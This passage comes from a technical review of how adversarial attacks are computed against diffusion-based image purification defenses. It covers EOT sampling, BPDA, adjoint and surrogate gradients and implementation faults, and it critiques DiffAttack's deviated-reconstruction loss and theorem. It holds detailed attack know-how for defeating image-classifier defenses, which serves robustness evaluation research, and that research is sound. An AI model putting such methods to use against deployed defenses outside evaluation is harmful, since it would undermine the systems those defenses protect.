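Every purification draws fresh noise, so every gradient is different. Kassis and colleagues measured the spread for DiffPure on one CIFAR-10 image. For each number of draws $N$, they computed the EOT gradient 20 times and averaged the distances from each gradient to the one farthest from it. The average fell steeply as $N$ grew and leveled off at around 64. They call the usual 10 to 20 draws workable but suboptimal. Sampling theory predicts this leveling off, since the spread should shrink as $1/\sqrt N$. Going from 10 draws to 64 would cut it by a factor of 2.5, while going from 64 to 128 would cut it by only another factor of 1.4.

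PGD's progress depends on how often noise flips the sign of a gradient. Suppose the true gradient at some pixel value is a tenth as large as the standard deviation between draws. If the averaged gradient is roughly Gaussian, a single draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time, 10 draws 62%, 20 draws 67% and 128 draws 87%. These figures are again the author's own. Shrinking the gradient without shrinking the noise pushes all these percentages toward 50%, so small gradients do matter here.

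This kind of noise slows PGD more than it stops it. Over 200 steps, a small tendency in the right direction adds up while the random errors partly cancel, whereas an error that points the same way at every step would not cancel. The attacker can therefore overcome a noisy gradient with more compute, at least if gradients from different draws point in broadly the same direction, which some later attack papers dispute.

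One comparison in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* comes close to isolating the effect of averaging over random draws. The paper runs several attacks through the same three-step stand-in for a diffusion purifier, then tests the resulting images on the real purifiers. The images come from an ImageNet-like set, and the perturbation budget is 4/255. DiffPGD, which takes one random draw per step, fools DiffPure on 49.0% of images. The paper's own attack, PGDTransfer, averages over five draws and fools it on 63.6%.

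The noise also seems to affect some attack algorithms more than others. Using the same gradient approximation for both attacks, Lee and Kim found that DiffPure kept 63.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only 46.84% under PGD with EOT. They therefore recommend PGD with EOT and remark that AutoAttack may not be ideal for randomized defenses. One possible reason is that AutoAttack adjusts its step size according to whether the loss has been rising, which is hard to judge when each evaluation of the loss uses different noise. Kassis and colleagues later ran AutoAttack with exact gradients and 128 draws per step, which reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% in only 10 steps. Improving the sampling may have been a better fix than replacing AutoAttack, although this run also changed the gradient.

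### What attackers do when memory runs out

Backpropagating through a network requires storing the intermediate results of the forward pass, so a hundred network calls need a hundred times the memory of one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* lists 11 diffusion purifiers and marks nine as prone to running out of memory this way. Attackers have found several ways around the limit, and each introduces its own kind of error.

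Identity BPDA, which replaces the purifier's Jacobian with the identity, needs almost no extra memory. In the linear model above, it treats every fraction in the table as 1. Suppose a tenth of the directions have variance 1, the rest have variance 0.001, and the classifier's gradient is spread evenly over all of them. Then nine tenths of the perturbation's squared length goes into directions that the purifier almost entirely removes. Under a budget on total length, a step along the BPDA gradient raises the loss by only about a third as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient.

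The measured effect is larger. Against DiffPure, PGDTransfer reached 63.6%, while BPDA with EOT reached 15.8% in the same comparison. The gap was much smaller on two blurring filters, where BPDA reached 77.6% and 81.8% and PGDTransfer reached 94.2% and 96.2%. Skipping the true backward pass also saved very little time, taking 2.2 minutes per image compared with 2.3.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes the failure to diffusion purifiers being far from the identity, since they make large changes even to clean images. This is probably right, but the size of the changes is indirect evidence, because BPDA depends on how the output responds to small changes in the input. For example, a purifier that added the same large pattern to every image would still have the identity as its Jacobian. In the linear model, the purifier damps some directions a hundred times more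 than others, which is a more specific reason why the identity is a bad guess.

Instead of using the identity on the backward pass, an attacker can train a network to imitate the purifier and use that network's gradient. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tried this on a different family of purifiers, image-compression models that encode and decode the picture before passing it to a classifier. They trained a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, to reproduce each model's output. For one compression model, Hyperprior, on ImageNet at 4/255, PGD with the model's own gradients left accuracy at 78.84%, no lower than on clean images. In a longer run of 400 steps, replacing those gradients with a random vector made practically no difference. Identity BPDA cut accuracy to 10.94%, and the U-Net's gradient cut it to 0.98%.

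For two other models, the U-Net substitute produced a weaker attack than the model's own gradients. At the same budget, the model's own gradients left HiFiC at 11.83% and the high-realism version of CRDR at 35.88%, while the U-Net left them at 24.04% and 47.62%. So a differentiable purifier can supply useless gradients, and a learned substitute sometimes makes the attack work, but nobody can tell in advance which will happen, so an evaluator has to try both.

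The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used to evaluate DiffPure, keeps the true purifier but avoids storing its history. It treats the reverse process as a continuous equation with drift $f$ and follows the gradient $g(t)=\partial L/\partial x(t)$ through a second equation,

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=-\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top}g$$

solved from the purified image back to the noised one. The noise term has no effect on this equation because its size doesn't depend on $x$. Memory stays constant however many steps there are. The catch is that $\partial f/\partial x$ must be evaluated at the states the purifier passed through, and the method reconstructs those by running the process in the opposite direction. Numerical errors make the reconstructed path drift away from the real one. The method is exact in theory, as Lee and Kim put it, but in practice it depends on the numerical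 solver. It also gives the derivative of an idealized continuous process, while the defense runs in discrete steps.

Lee and Kim's solution is a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker replaces the 100-step purifier with, say, a 10-step one for both the forward and backward passes when computing gradients. This gives the exact gradient of a slightly different defense. Judging by the linear model, a chain this short should be enough. The attacker then tests the finished image on the full purifier. The surrogate also saves substantial time. Räber and colleagues report that Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier takes over 60 minutes for 100 images on an RTX 3090 graphics card. At 36 seconds per purification, a PGD run that needs 4,000 of them would take 40 hours per image.

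Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the full purifier. On the forward pass, the attacker stores only the image state at each step, which for 100 CIFAR-10 states takes about 1.2 megabytes. On the backward pass, the software takes the last stored state, reruns that one step while keeping its intermediate results, multiplies the incoming gradient by the step's Jacobian, and discards everything except the new gradient:

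$$g_t=\nabla_{x_t}\big\langle x_{t-\Delta},\,g_{t-\Delta}\big\rangle \quad\text{with } g_{t-\Delta}\text{ held constant}$$

It then moves to the previous state. The whole procedure adds one forward pass. The segment-wise backpropagation in Kang and colleagues' DiffAttack works this way, rebuilding one segment of the chain at a time and passing the gradient along. Kassis and colleagues classify it simply as checkpointing. An attacker can use it without DiffAttack's deviated-reconstruction loss, or use the loss without it.

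### Changing only the gradient method

In 2023, Lee and Kim attacked the same defenses with PGD and EOT, and varied how they computed the gradient. They used 200 steps, 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Gradient method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Identity BPDA | 81.45% |
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate process | 46.84% |
| GDMP | Identity BPDA | 75.59% |
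| GDMP | Surrogate process | 24.06% |

The loss does not use the purifier's states or its reconstruction, yet DiffPure lost 27.5 points and GDMP lost 51.5. End-to-end attacks had stalled largely because their gradients were wrong.

Lee and Kim observe that the surrogate process has less randomness because it draws noise at fewer steps. Part of its improvement over the adjoint method may come from that, so pointing the wrong way on average may not have been the only problem with the adjoint method's gradients.

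Another test in the same paper avoids this complication by using ordinary backpropagation with no shortening. It examines SODEF, a defense that uses a differential equation but no diffusion model. Without SODEF, the classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With SODEF, its robust accuracy was 57.76% under an attack using the adjoint method and 49.28% under one using full backpropagation. SODEF had made the classifier slightly easier to attack, although it appeared to be an improvement when tested with the adjoint method.

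### Faults in gradients that should be exact

By 2024 several groups were using checkpointing, which ought to have settled the matter. But *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, using exact gradients and AutoAttack, reported 62.11% robust accuracy for DiffPure. That is much higher than the 46.84% Lee and Kim got from an approximation. Some of the difference must come from AutoAttack, which had left 63.60% in Lee and Kim's hands too. Kassis and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, argue that faulty code is also to blame. They list five problems in earlier attacks:

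- Too few draws. Standard attack software purifies the copies for EOT one after another, which is slow, so evaluators settled for small numbers. DiffGrad runs them in parallel and allows up to 128 on CIFAR-10. Combined with stopping as soon as the attack succeeds, this is up to 41 times faster.
- Mismatched times. The usual library for solving these equations, torchsde, converts the starting time into its own number format and subtracts small increments from it. Checkpointing code that keeps time as an ordinary number rounds differently, so the backward pass calls the score network at slightly different times from the forward pass.
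- Unrepeated randomness. In plain DiffPure the fresh noise is simply added at each step and drops out of the derivative, so using other noise on the backward pass does no harm. In guided purifiers the guidance can itself depend on random draws, and then the attacker must replay them exactly. Graphics cards add a tiny error of their own by choosing different computing routines on the two passes.
- Missing guidance gradients. In a guided purifier the input affects every denoising step, and earlier code ignored those paths.
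- A misapplied surrogate process. DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, ran the purifier forward in fine steps and then backpropagated in coarse ones, using states from the fine run. The gradient belongs to neither process.

Kassis and colleagues found the fault in DiffHammer by reading its code, but they are less certain about the mismatched times, saying only that several earlier implementations "likely" use torchsde.

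They also measured how much some of the faults change the gradient, each time on a single CIFAR-10 image. With mismatched times, the relative error passed 90% at a diffusion length of 0.03 and reached 100% at DiffPure's usual 0.1. DiffHammer's surrogate gave an error of about 100% at the step sizes DiffHammer used. For GDMP without guidance gradients, the error exceeded 10,000 times the length of the correct gradient after 36 steps. Routine-switching on graphics cards caused an error of less than 0.01%.

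These numbers are less informative than they look. The relative error is the length of the difference between the two gradients, divided by the length of the correct one. If the wrong gradient is $r$ times as long as the correct one and makes an angle $\theta$ with it, the relative error is

$$e=\sqrt{1+r^2-2r\cos\theta}$$

A relative error of 100% is possible at any angle below 90° between the faulty gradient and the correct one, although Kassis and colleagues take it to mean that the two are nearly orthogonal. The error $e$ equals 1 whenever $r=2\cos\theta$, where $r$ is the faulty gradient's length divided by the correct one's and $\theta$ is the angle between them. For example, a gradient that points in exactly the right direction but is twice as long has an error of 100%, and PGD would take the same step with either. Two orthogonal gradients of equal length have an error of 141%. The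 GDMP figure implies that the incomplete gradient was about 10,000 times as long as the correct one, but it doesn't determine the direction. The share of pixel values with the correct sign would have been a better measure for attacks like PGD.

Attack results are more persuasive. Kassis and colleagues repeated the stricter protocol of *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. This protocol purifies the finished image 20 times and counts the attack as a success if even one of the purified copies is misclassified. They used AutoAttack with 20 steps and only 10 draws per step, so heavier sampling can't explain the outcome.

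| Defense | Robust accuracy, earlier checkpointing | Robust accuracy, DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 56.25% | 30.86% |
| GDMP | 40.97% | 10.55% |

Both columns use the ordinary classification loss. With 256 test images, sampling error is around three percentage points, too small to explain differences of 25 and 30 points. The comparison doesn't show which fault caused these differences. For DiffPure, which has no guidance, the mismatched times are the most likely cause.

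Once the code is correct, exact gradients improve only modestly on Lee and Kim's approximation, the surrogate process. With a single purification of each attacked image, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.05% under DiffGrad, which uses exact gradients, and 48.28% under the surrogate process (as quoted by Kassis and colleagues, slightly above the figure in Lee and Kim's main results). With a majority vote over 10 purifications, Kassis and colleagues got 39.45% with exact gradients and 43.75% with the surrogate process. They say this proves the advantage of exact gradients "unequivocally", but the gap is 11 images out of 256. On GDMP, robust accuracy was 19.53% with exact gradients and 24.53% with the surrogate process, and the guidance gradients probably contributed to that gap.

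The single-purification runs with DiffGrad used only 10 attack steps, so they may still overstate robustness. Räber and colleagues found that 10 steps were far too few against compression purifiers. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the accuracy of the high-realism CRDR model, a deterministic defense, fell from 36.10% after 10 PGD steps to 19.22% after 400.

### Purifiers that need second derivatives

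Missing guidance gradients do the most damage when the input enters the purifier in no other way. Consider one guided denoising step in simplified form, with squared distance as the guide:

$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t)-s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\lVert x_t-x_a\rVert^2+\text{noise}=\mu_\theta(x_t)-2s\,\Sigma\,(x_t-x_a)+\text{noise}$$

The attacked image $x_a$ appears inside the gradient term. To find how $x_{t-1}$ depends on $x_a$, the attacker has to differentiate that gradient again, which here gives $2s\Sigma$ at every step. By default, automatic differentiation software computes the inner gradient without recording how it depends on its inputs. The attacker's code then runs without an error but treats the contribution as zero.

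If the software mistakenly drops the guidance paths, an attack on GDMP loses only part of the gradient, because GDMP also starts denoising from a noised copy of the input. MimicDiffusion, a 2024 defense, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the same mistake leaves no path from the loss back to the input.

Purifiers that search for their output by an inner optimization have the same problem. Suppose the purifier improves a candidate $u$ by gradient steps on some energy $E(u,x)$, as Defense-GAN does in its search for a code. Differentiating one step $u_{k+1}=u_k-\eta\nabla_uE(u_k,x)$ with respect to the input gives

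$$\frac{\partial u_{k+1}}{\partial x}=\Big(I-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial u^2}\Big)\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial x}-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial u\,\partial x}$$

If the search starts at a random point, $\partial u_0/\partial x$ is zero, and the input has influence only through the last term. An attack that omits second derivatives then gets a gradient of exactly zero, even if the defense is vulnerable. An evaluator who looks at the gradient can easily catch this omission. In GDMP, it is harder to notice because the remaining path still gives a nonzero gradient.

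MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues attacked it again with AutoAttack at 8/255, this time with the guidance gradients, 128 draws per step and 128 purifications of each attacked image. Worst-case accuracy over the 128 runs was 2.73%, and majority-vote accuracy was 25.78%. With a larger classifier, the reported accuracy was 92.26%, compared with 4.3% worst-case and 27.73% majority-vote accuracy under the new attack.

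The drop from 92.67% to 2.73% reflects both a better attack and a harsher rule, which gives the attacker 128 tries. The majority-vote result allows a fairer estimate of the attack's own effect. When the vote is wrong, at most half of the runs can be correct, so one-run accuracy on the same attacked images is at most $25.78+74.22/2\approx 63\%$. The attack itself therefore accounts for at least about 30 of the lost percentage points, and probably many more.

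PGDTransfer provides independent evidence that MimicDiffusion is weak, without differentiating through it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* prepares its attacked images on the three-step stand-in and then passes them to MimicDiffusion, using larger images and half the CIFAR-10 budget. PGDTransfer succeeded on 80.8% of the images, compared with 48.6% for BPDA with EOT and 24.8% for PGD against the classifier alone.

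## What does the deviated-reconstruction loss reward?

In DiffAttack (NeurIPS 2023), Kang and colleagues attributed the stall to depth. DiffPure calls a network with tens of layers a hundred times or more, which makes a computation thousands of layers long, and they expected the classifier's gradient to vanish or explode on its way back. Segment-wise backpropagation limited memory use but did not shorten the path, so they added a second loss on the purifier's intermediate states, which are closer to the input.

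### The loss and one iteration of the attack

Write $x_t$ for the state at time step $t$ while the purifier is adding noise, and $x'_t$ for the state at the same time step while it is removing noise. The deviated-reconstruction loss is

$$L_{\text{dev}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[w(t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[d(x_t,x'_t)\,\big|\,x_a\big]\Big]$$

The inner average is over the purifier's random draws for the attacked image $x_a$, and the outer average is over time steps. Kang and colleagues sample the time steps uniformly and set each weight $w(t)$ to one over the number of sampled steps, so the loss is a plain average. Their definition does not specify the distance $d$, and the calculations below use squared Euclidean distance.

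The attack maximizes a sum,

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda L_{\text{dev}}$$

with $\lambda=1$. The classifier's loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is cross-entropy in a first round. In a second round it is the DLR loss, a margin between the true class's score and the best wrong one, divided by the spread of the scores so that rescaling them changes nothing.

For a purifier with 100 steps, one iteration goes like this:

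1. Add noise to the current image one step at a time and store $x_1,\dots,x_{100}$. DiffPure would jump straight to $x_{100}$, but the loss needs the states in between.
2. Denoise from $x_{100}$ and store $x'_{99},\dots,x'_0$. Classify $x'_0$ to get $L_{\text{cls}}$, and compute the distances at the sampled time steps.
3. Backpropagate from $x'_0$. Whenever the backward pass reaches a sampled state, add the gradient of that state's own distance. (The published pseudocode shows only the gradient that arrives from $x'_0$.) Each distance also depends on $x_t$, which passes a gradient straight back through the noising steps without touching the score network.
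4. Repeat with fresh noise for 20 draws in all, and average the gradients.
5. Step along the average to a trial image $z$, then blend in some momentum:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x^k+0.75\,(z-x^k)+0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\big)$$

6. If the combined loss $L$ is the highest so far, save the new image as the attack's current answer.

The attack runs for 100 iterations. Its step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and halves at set checkpoints, a scheme from AutoAttack.

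The attack ranks candidate images by the combined loss when deciding which to save, so it can replace an image that the defense misclassifies with one that the defense labels correctly but reconstructs badly. Kang and colleagues have a good reason to keep optimizing after the first misclassification, because the defense is random and one error doesn't show that the image will fool it often. That justifies continuing to raise the classifier's loss, but it doesn't explain why deviation should help choose the final image.

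### Why use a distance?

Kang and colleagues use a distance as the loss inside the chain. A distance needs no training or labels, and it works at any noise level. They rejected the more obvious option of classifying the intermediate states because those states are noisy, and a classifier that has only seen clean images gives poor gradients on them. An attacker could train a separate classifier for each noise level, but they judged that this would take too much computation.

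There is a cheaper option that they don't discuss. The score network's noise prediction gives an estimate of the clean image in a single call,

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x'_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and an ordinary classifier can label that. The estimate is blurry when there is a lot of noise, because it averages over many possible clean images, but it is much closer to the classifier's training data than the noisy state is. So an attacker could attach a classification loss almost anywhere in the chain for one extra network call per sampled step.

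The other half of Kang and colleagues' argument is the shorter path. With 100 steps, $x'_{90}$ is ten network calls from the input, while the purified image is a hundred calls away. They accept that $L_{\text{dev}}$ does not improve the gradient of $L_{\text{cls}}$, but expect it to help indirectly because a badly reconstructed image is more likely to be misclassified. Their argument depends on this link between reconstruction and misclassification, which can fail even if the gradient of $L_{\text{dev}}$ is perfect.

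### Which time steps are close to the input?

The DiffAttack paper contradicts itself about which time steps help with vanishing gradients. When it introduces the loss, it places large time steps in the shallow layers, close to the input, and credits them with relieving vanishing gradients. When it discusses the ablation, it says that large time steps suffer from vanishing gradients and small ones avoid them.

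The pseudocode in the appendix makes the indexing clear. The backward pass starts with the gradient at $x'_0$, works through $x'_1$, $x'_2$ and so on up to $x'_T$, and then crosses the noising steps to reach the input. A large $t$ therefore means a short path to the input, as in the first passage. The second passage makes sense if it counts time from the start of denoising. Its labels suggest that it does, since it calls the range from 0 to $T/3$ the "initial" stage and the range from $2T/3$ to $T$ the "final" one.

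In the ablation, Kang and colleagues applied the loss to $T/3$ time steps, taken from the initial stage, from the final stage, or uniformly from the whole range. Uniform sampling lowered robust accuracy the most. They explain this as a trade-off in which a loss near the input has a clean gradient but no control over the later steps, while a loss near the output controls those steps but lacks a clean gradient.

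The steps nearest the input didn't do best, although one might expect them to if vanishing gradients were the main obstacle. A simpler reason to expect little from those steps is that denoising starts from the last noised state, so $x'_T=x_T$ and the distance has to build up from zero.

### How much does the coefficient matter?

Kang and colleagues tested three values of $\lambda$ on DiffPure with CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 54.69% at $\lambda=0.1$, 46.88% at $\lambda=1$ and 53.12% at $\lambda=10$. They interpret this as a trade-off in which a small $\lambda$ leaves the attack exposed to bad gradients and a large one leaves the classifier with too little influence.

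The results omit $\lambda=0$, the most useful value. With that setting, the same code would have run the ordinary end-to-end attack, so comparing the results would have shown how much the new loss contributes. The closest available comparison is the 46.84% that Lee and Kim got in the same year without such a loss, but they also used a different gradient method and attack algorithm.

The three accuracies equal 35/64, 30/64 and 34/64 to the last printed digit, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that this ablation used 64 images. Kang and colleagues describe averaging over three seeds on 512 images, and such an average would be a multiple of 1/64 only about one time in 24. If the ablation did use 64 images, the second accuracy is five images below the first and four below the third, and each accuracy has a standard error of about six percentage points.

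The compute makes a small sample plausible. On their graphics card, one gradient for a batch of 16 images took 2.67 seconds with 30 steps and 85.81 seconds with 1,000, so 100 steps should take about 9 seconds. An attack round needs 2,000 gradients per batch. For 512 images that is more than six days, and two rounds with three seeds would take over a month for each value of $\lambda$. (The estimate, like the arithmetic on 64ths, is the author's own.)

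The value $\lambda=1$ is also meaningful only for a particular choice of $d$. Summing the squared differences over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image instead of averaging them would multiply the loss by 3,072, so anyone who reuses the loss with another distance has to tune $\lambda$ again.

### Testing Theorem 1

Kang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that raising $L_{\text{dev}}$ makes the score network inaccurate. Take one clean image and its attacked version, which differ by $\delta$. Let $p_t$ and $p'_t$ be the distributions of the clean image's noised and denoised states, and let $q_t$ and $q'_t$ be the same for the attacked image. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, so it lies between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 is

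$$D_{TV}(q_t,q'_t)\;\le\;\tfrac12\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s_\theta-\nabla\log q'_t\rVert^2+C_1}\;+\;\sqrt{2-2e^{-C_2\lVert\delta\rVert^2}}\;+\;\epsilon_{re}$$

with

$$C_1=(L_u+8M^2)\int_t^T\beta(s)\,ds,\qquad C_2=\frac{1}{8(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

Here $L_u$ bounds the score network's squared error on clean images, $M$ bounds the length of the true score, and $\epsilon_{re}$ bounds the gap between $p_t$ and $p'_t$.

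The proof goes from $q_t$ to $q'_t$ by way of the clean image. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two is at most the sum of three legs, from $q_t$ to $p_t$, from there to $p'_t$, and finally to $q'_t$. Each leg has its own bound:

- $D_{TV}(q_t,p_t)$ compares two Gaussians of equal width whose centers differ because of $\delta$. Another measure of difference, the Hellinger distance, has an exact formula for Gaussians and gives the term with $C_2$.
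- $D_{TV}(p_t,p'_t)$ is at most $\epsilon_{re}$ by assumption, on the grounds that the purifier reconstructs clean images well.
- $D_{TV}(p'_t,q'_t)$ compares the two denoised distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by their KL divergence. The Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes under a random process, turns that divergence into an integral of differences between scores. Inserting $s_\theta$ between the two scores gives the square root with $C_1$.

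From this, Kang and colleagues argue that a large $L_{\text{dev}}$ indicates a large left-hand side, which requires a large score-matching error on the right. The argument works only if the other terms on the right total less than 1. The following check of their sizes is the author's own and uses CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with DiffPure's usual 100 steps.

On the scale from −1 to 1, the full perturbation has $\lVert\delta\rVert^2\approx 12.1$. At step 100, $1-\bar\alpha\approx 0.103$, so $C_2\approx 1.21$ and the exponent is about −14.7. The perturbation term is then

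$$\sqrt{2-2e^{-14.7}}\approx 1.414$$

No total variation distance exceeds 1, so the inequality holds however large the score network's error is. At earlier time steps, $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is smaller and the term is even closer to $\sqrt2$. The term drops below 1 only for budgets under about 1.7/255.

A sharper inequality wouldn't help. The noised clean image and the noised attacked image are about ten standard deviations apart, so the exact value of $D_{TV}(q_t,p_t)$ at step 100 is within a millionth of 1, the largest value it can take. Any proof that takes this route through the clean image therefore reaches the maximum with this first distance alone.

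The other terms are no better. For a single image, as in the proof, the score is the added noise divided by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, up to sign. Strictly speaking, the score has no upper bound, but its typical length at step 100 is about 173. Even with $M=173$ and only one denoising step, the first term is at least 11 for a perfect network. Near $t=0$, $\epsilon_{re}$ can't be small, because $p_0$ is a single point, the clean image, while the purifier's outputs scatter widely. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) purified the same clean CIFAR-10 image with many noise draws and found that the results were about 3.3 from their common center. The full 8/255 perturbation has length 1.74 on the same scale.

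A companion theorem covers purifiers that use a DDPM. Its corresponding perturbation term is 0.54 at step 100, which would leave some room. But the formula multiplies $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ by $1-\bar\alpha_t$, whereas the same calculation in Theorem 1 divides by it. Dividing instead gives 1.41 again.

The argument also has problems on both sides of the theorem. A large distance between samples doesn't imply a large total variation distance between their distributions. Two independent draws from the same Gaussian at DiffPure's noise level are typically about 25 apart, although the total variation distance is zero. On the right-hand side, the theorem compares $s_\theta$ with the score of the attacked image's reconstructions, $q'_t$. A network that modeled natural images perfectly would still differ from that score, so a large difference isn't evidence that the network has made a mistake.

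The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the loss to work at this budget, though the loss may still be useful in practice.

### A large gap can mean the purifier succeeded

$L_{\text{dev}}$ rewards a large difference between the purifier's input and its reconstruction, whether the purifier has removed the attack or changed what the picture shows. If an attacker adds a fine checkerboard pattern to a picture and the purifier removes it completely, the input and the reconstruction differ by the checkerboard, so the deviation is large even though the classifier sees a clean picture. The deviation is also large if the purifier turns a cat into a dog.

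The linear Gaussian model from the previous section shows which of these the loss favors when the score network is exact. Along a direction in which clean images have variance $v$, the random purifier passes on a fraction $k=av/(av+1-a)$ of whatever is in the input, where $a$ is the share of signal variance left after noising. If the clean image has the value $x$ in that direction and the attacker adds $\delta$, the expected squared gap between input and reconstruction is

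$$(1-k)^2\,(x+\delta)^2+\text{constant}$$

The constant comes from the purifier's randomness and doesn't depend on the input. An attacker who gives $\delta$ the same sign as $x$ raises the squared gap by $(1-k)^2(2|x||\delta|+\delta^2)$. The table shows this increase for $a=0.90$, with $\delta$ at 0.063 (8/255 on the −1-to-1 scale) and $|x|$ at its typical size, $\sqrt v$. These are also the author's own figures.

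| Variance $v$ of clean images in this direction | Fraction of perturbation passed on | Increase in squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0013 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.0121 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0139 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0078 |

The increase is smallest in the one direction where nearly all the perturbation reaches the classifier, and about ten times larger where the purifier removes 92% of it. In the last row the increase falls again because the image has so little in that direction to exaggerate. In this model, then, maximizing the deviation mostly means adding perturbations that the purifier will remove.

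Moving the loss to intermediate states doesn't change this. In the same model the average gap at time step $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_t-x'_t]=\frac{\bar\alpha_t-\bar\alpha_T}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(\bar\alpha_T v+1-\bar\alpha_T\big)}\,(x+\delta)$$

The variance $v$ appears only in the second factor of the denominator, which is the same at every time step. Each intermediate distance therefore weights directions in the same proportions as the final one and differs only in strength. In a 100-step denoising, the part of the squared gap that depends on the input reaches 3% of its final size after 10 steps and 53% after 50. The states with the shortest gradient path therefore carry almost none of the signal. That may be why the stage nearest the input did poorly in the ablation, but it doesn't explain why the stage nearest the output also did worse than uniform sampling.

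The model leaves out the errors of a real score network, which are exactly the failures that Kang and colleagues hope to exploit. They infer from their results that the network's estimates are badly wrong in some regions of the intermediate states. Pushing an image toward something improbable may well reach such regions, since the network never trained there, but an attacker can't tell from the size of the gap whether it has.

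Measurements on real images also suggest that the gap is a poor guide. Liu and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255 and purified them with a DDPM. The average distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after. BPDA attacks and uniform noise gave the same pattern, so purification usually moves an attacked image farther from the original. Most of that displacement comes from the purifier's own noise. When Liu and Wei varied the noise and the input separately, the noise accounted for about 170 times as much variance in the output. An attacker who maximizes the distance between input and output is trying to raise a quantity that is already large and mostly outside their control, which makes averaging over draws even more necessary.

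### Why the attack needs the classifier's loss

The deviated-reconstruction loss contains no label. Without $L_{\text{cls}}$, the attack would have no preference between a wrong dog and a slightly different cat. In the linear model, the combined gradient along one direction is

$$k\,g+2\lambda(1-k)^2(x+\delta)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image. The first term is strong where perturbations survive, and the second where they don't. Under a per-pixel budget the two terms have to share. AutoAttack moves each pixel value according to the sign of the total gradient, so wherever the deviation term is larger, the attacker spends that pixel's 8/255 on a pattern that the purifier will probably remove.

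This predicts that a large $\lambda$ should weaken the attack, and accuracy did rise from 46.88% to 53.12% between $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=10$. It also predicts that $\lambda=0.1$ should beat $\lambda=1$, but $\lambda=1$ did better in the ablation. If that result holds up on more images, the loss must be doing something useful that the linear model doesn't capture, such as finding errors in the score network or adding a less noisy gradient. Kassis and colleagues, however, call the per-step losses suboptimal. They argue that an accurate gradient of the classifier's loss already steers the purifier toward bad outputs, so forcing the states apart can only interfere.

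In the linear model, the joint attacks of Yoon and colleagues push the input in the better direction, toward its purified version. This removes the parts of the perturbation that the purifier would remove anyway and leaves more of the budget for the parts that survive. The weak results of those attacks are little evidence against the idea, because the attacks used a poor classifier gradient.

### Comparing with the clean image's reconstruction

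An attacker who wants a purifier-targeted objective that rewards survival can change the reference point. Instead of comparing the attacked image with its own reconstruction, compare its reconstruction with that of the clean image, using the same random draws $\omega$ for both:

$$L_{\text{ref}}=\lVert P(x+\delta;\omega)-P(x;\omega)\rVert^2$$

Sharing the random draws cancels most of the purifier's randomness, along with the changes it makes to clean images anyway, leaving the effect of the perturbation. In the linear model this loss equals $k^2\delta^2$, so for a perturbation of fixed size it is about 120 times larger in the direction with variance 1 than in the one with variance 0.01. For the checkerboard, the loss would be zero.

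Liu and Wei measure almost the same quantity for a different purpose. Their compression rate is the distance between the two reconstructions divided by the length of the perturbation, again with the purifier's noise fixed. They average it over random perturbations and find that it predicts robust accuracy well when the attacker knows the noise draws. The table compares three ways of running a diffusion model as a purifier. DDPM is the usual random process, "denoising only" skips the initial noising, and DDIM makes the denoising deterministic. The last two columns are for 100 steps.

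| Purifier | Distance from clean image after purification | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, known draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.64 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| Denoising only | 3.08 | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 2.81 | 0.281 | 10.9% |

Purifiers with lower compression rates have higher robust accuracy, and their order is the same at 20, 50 and 150 steps. Distance from the clean image doesn't give the same ranking, since DDIM stays closest to the original and is the easiest to attack. Three purifiers are a small sample, and comparing defenses is different from comparing perturbations of a single image. Still, the result fits the linear model, in which an attack's success depends on what gets through the purifier rather than on how much the purifier changes the image in total.

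The gradient of $L_{\text{ref}}$ is zero at $\delta=0$, so the attack has to start from a random perturbation. The attack also has to include the classifier's loss, because a perturbation can survive purification without affecting the label, as a slight change in overall brightness often would.

The loss doesn't offer a shortcut through the denoising chain either. Near the input, the score network has hardly acted, so the states there don't show which perturbations will survive. After ten of 100 denoising steps in the linear model, 94% of a perturbation along the direction with variance 1 remains, compared with 79% along the direction with variance 0.01. After all 100 steps, 90% and 8% remain. To get that distinction from fewer network calls, an attacker can use a purifier with fewer, larger steps, as in Lee and Kim's surrogate process, and then differentiate the classifier's loss through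 it directly.

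## Did the new loss or the better gradients lower the measured robustness?

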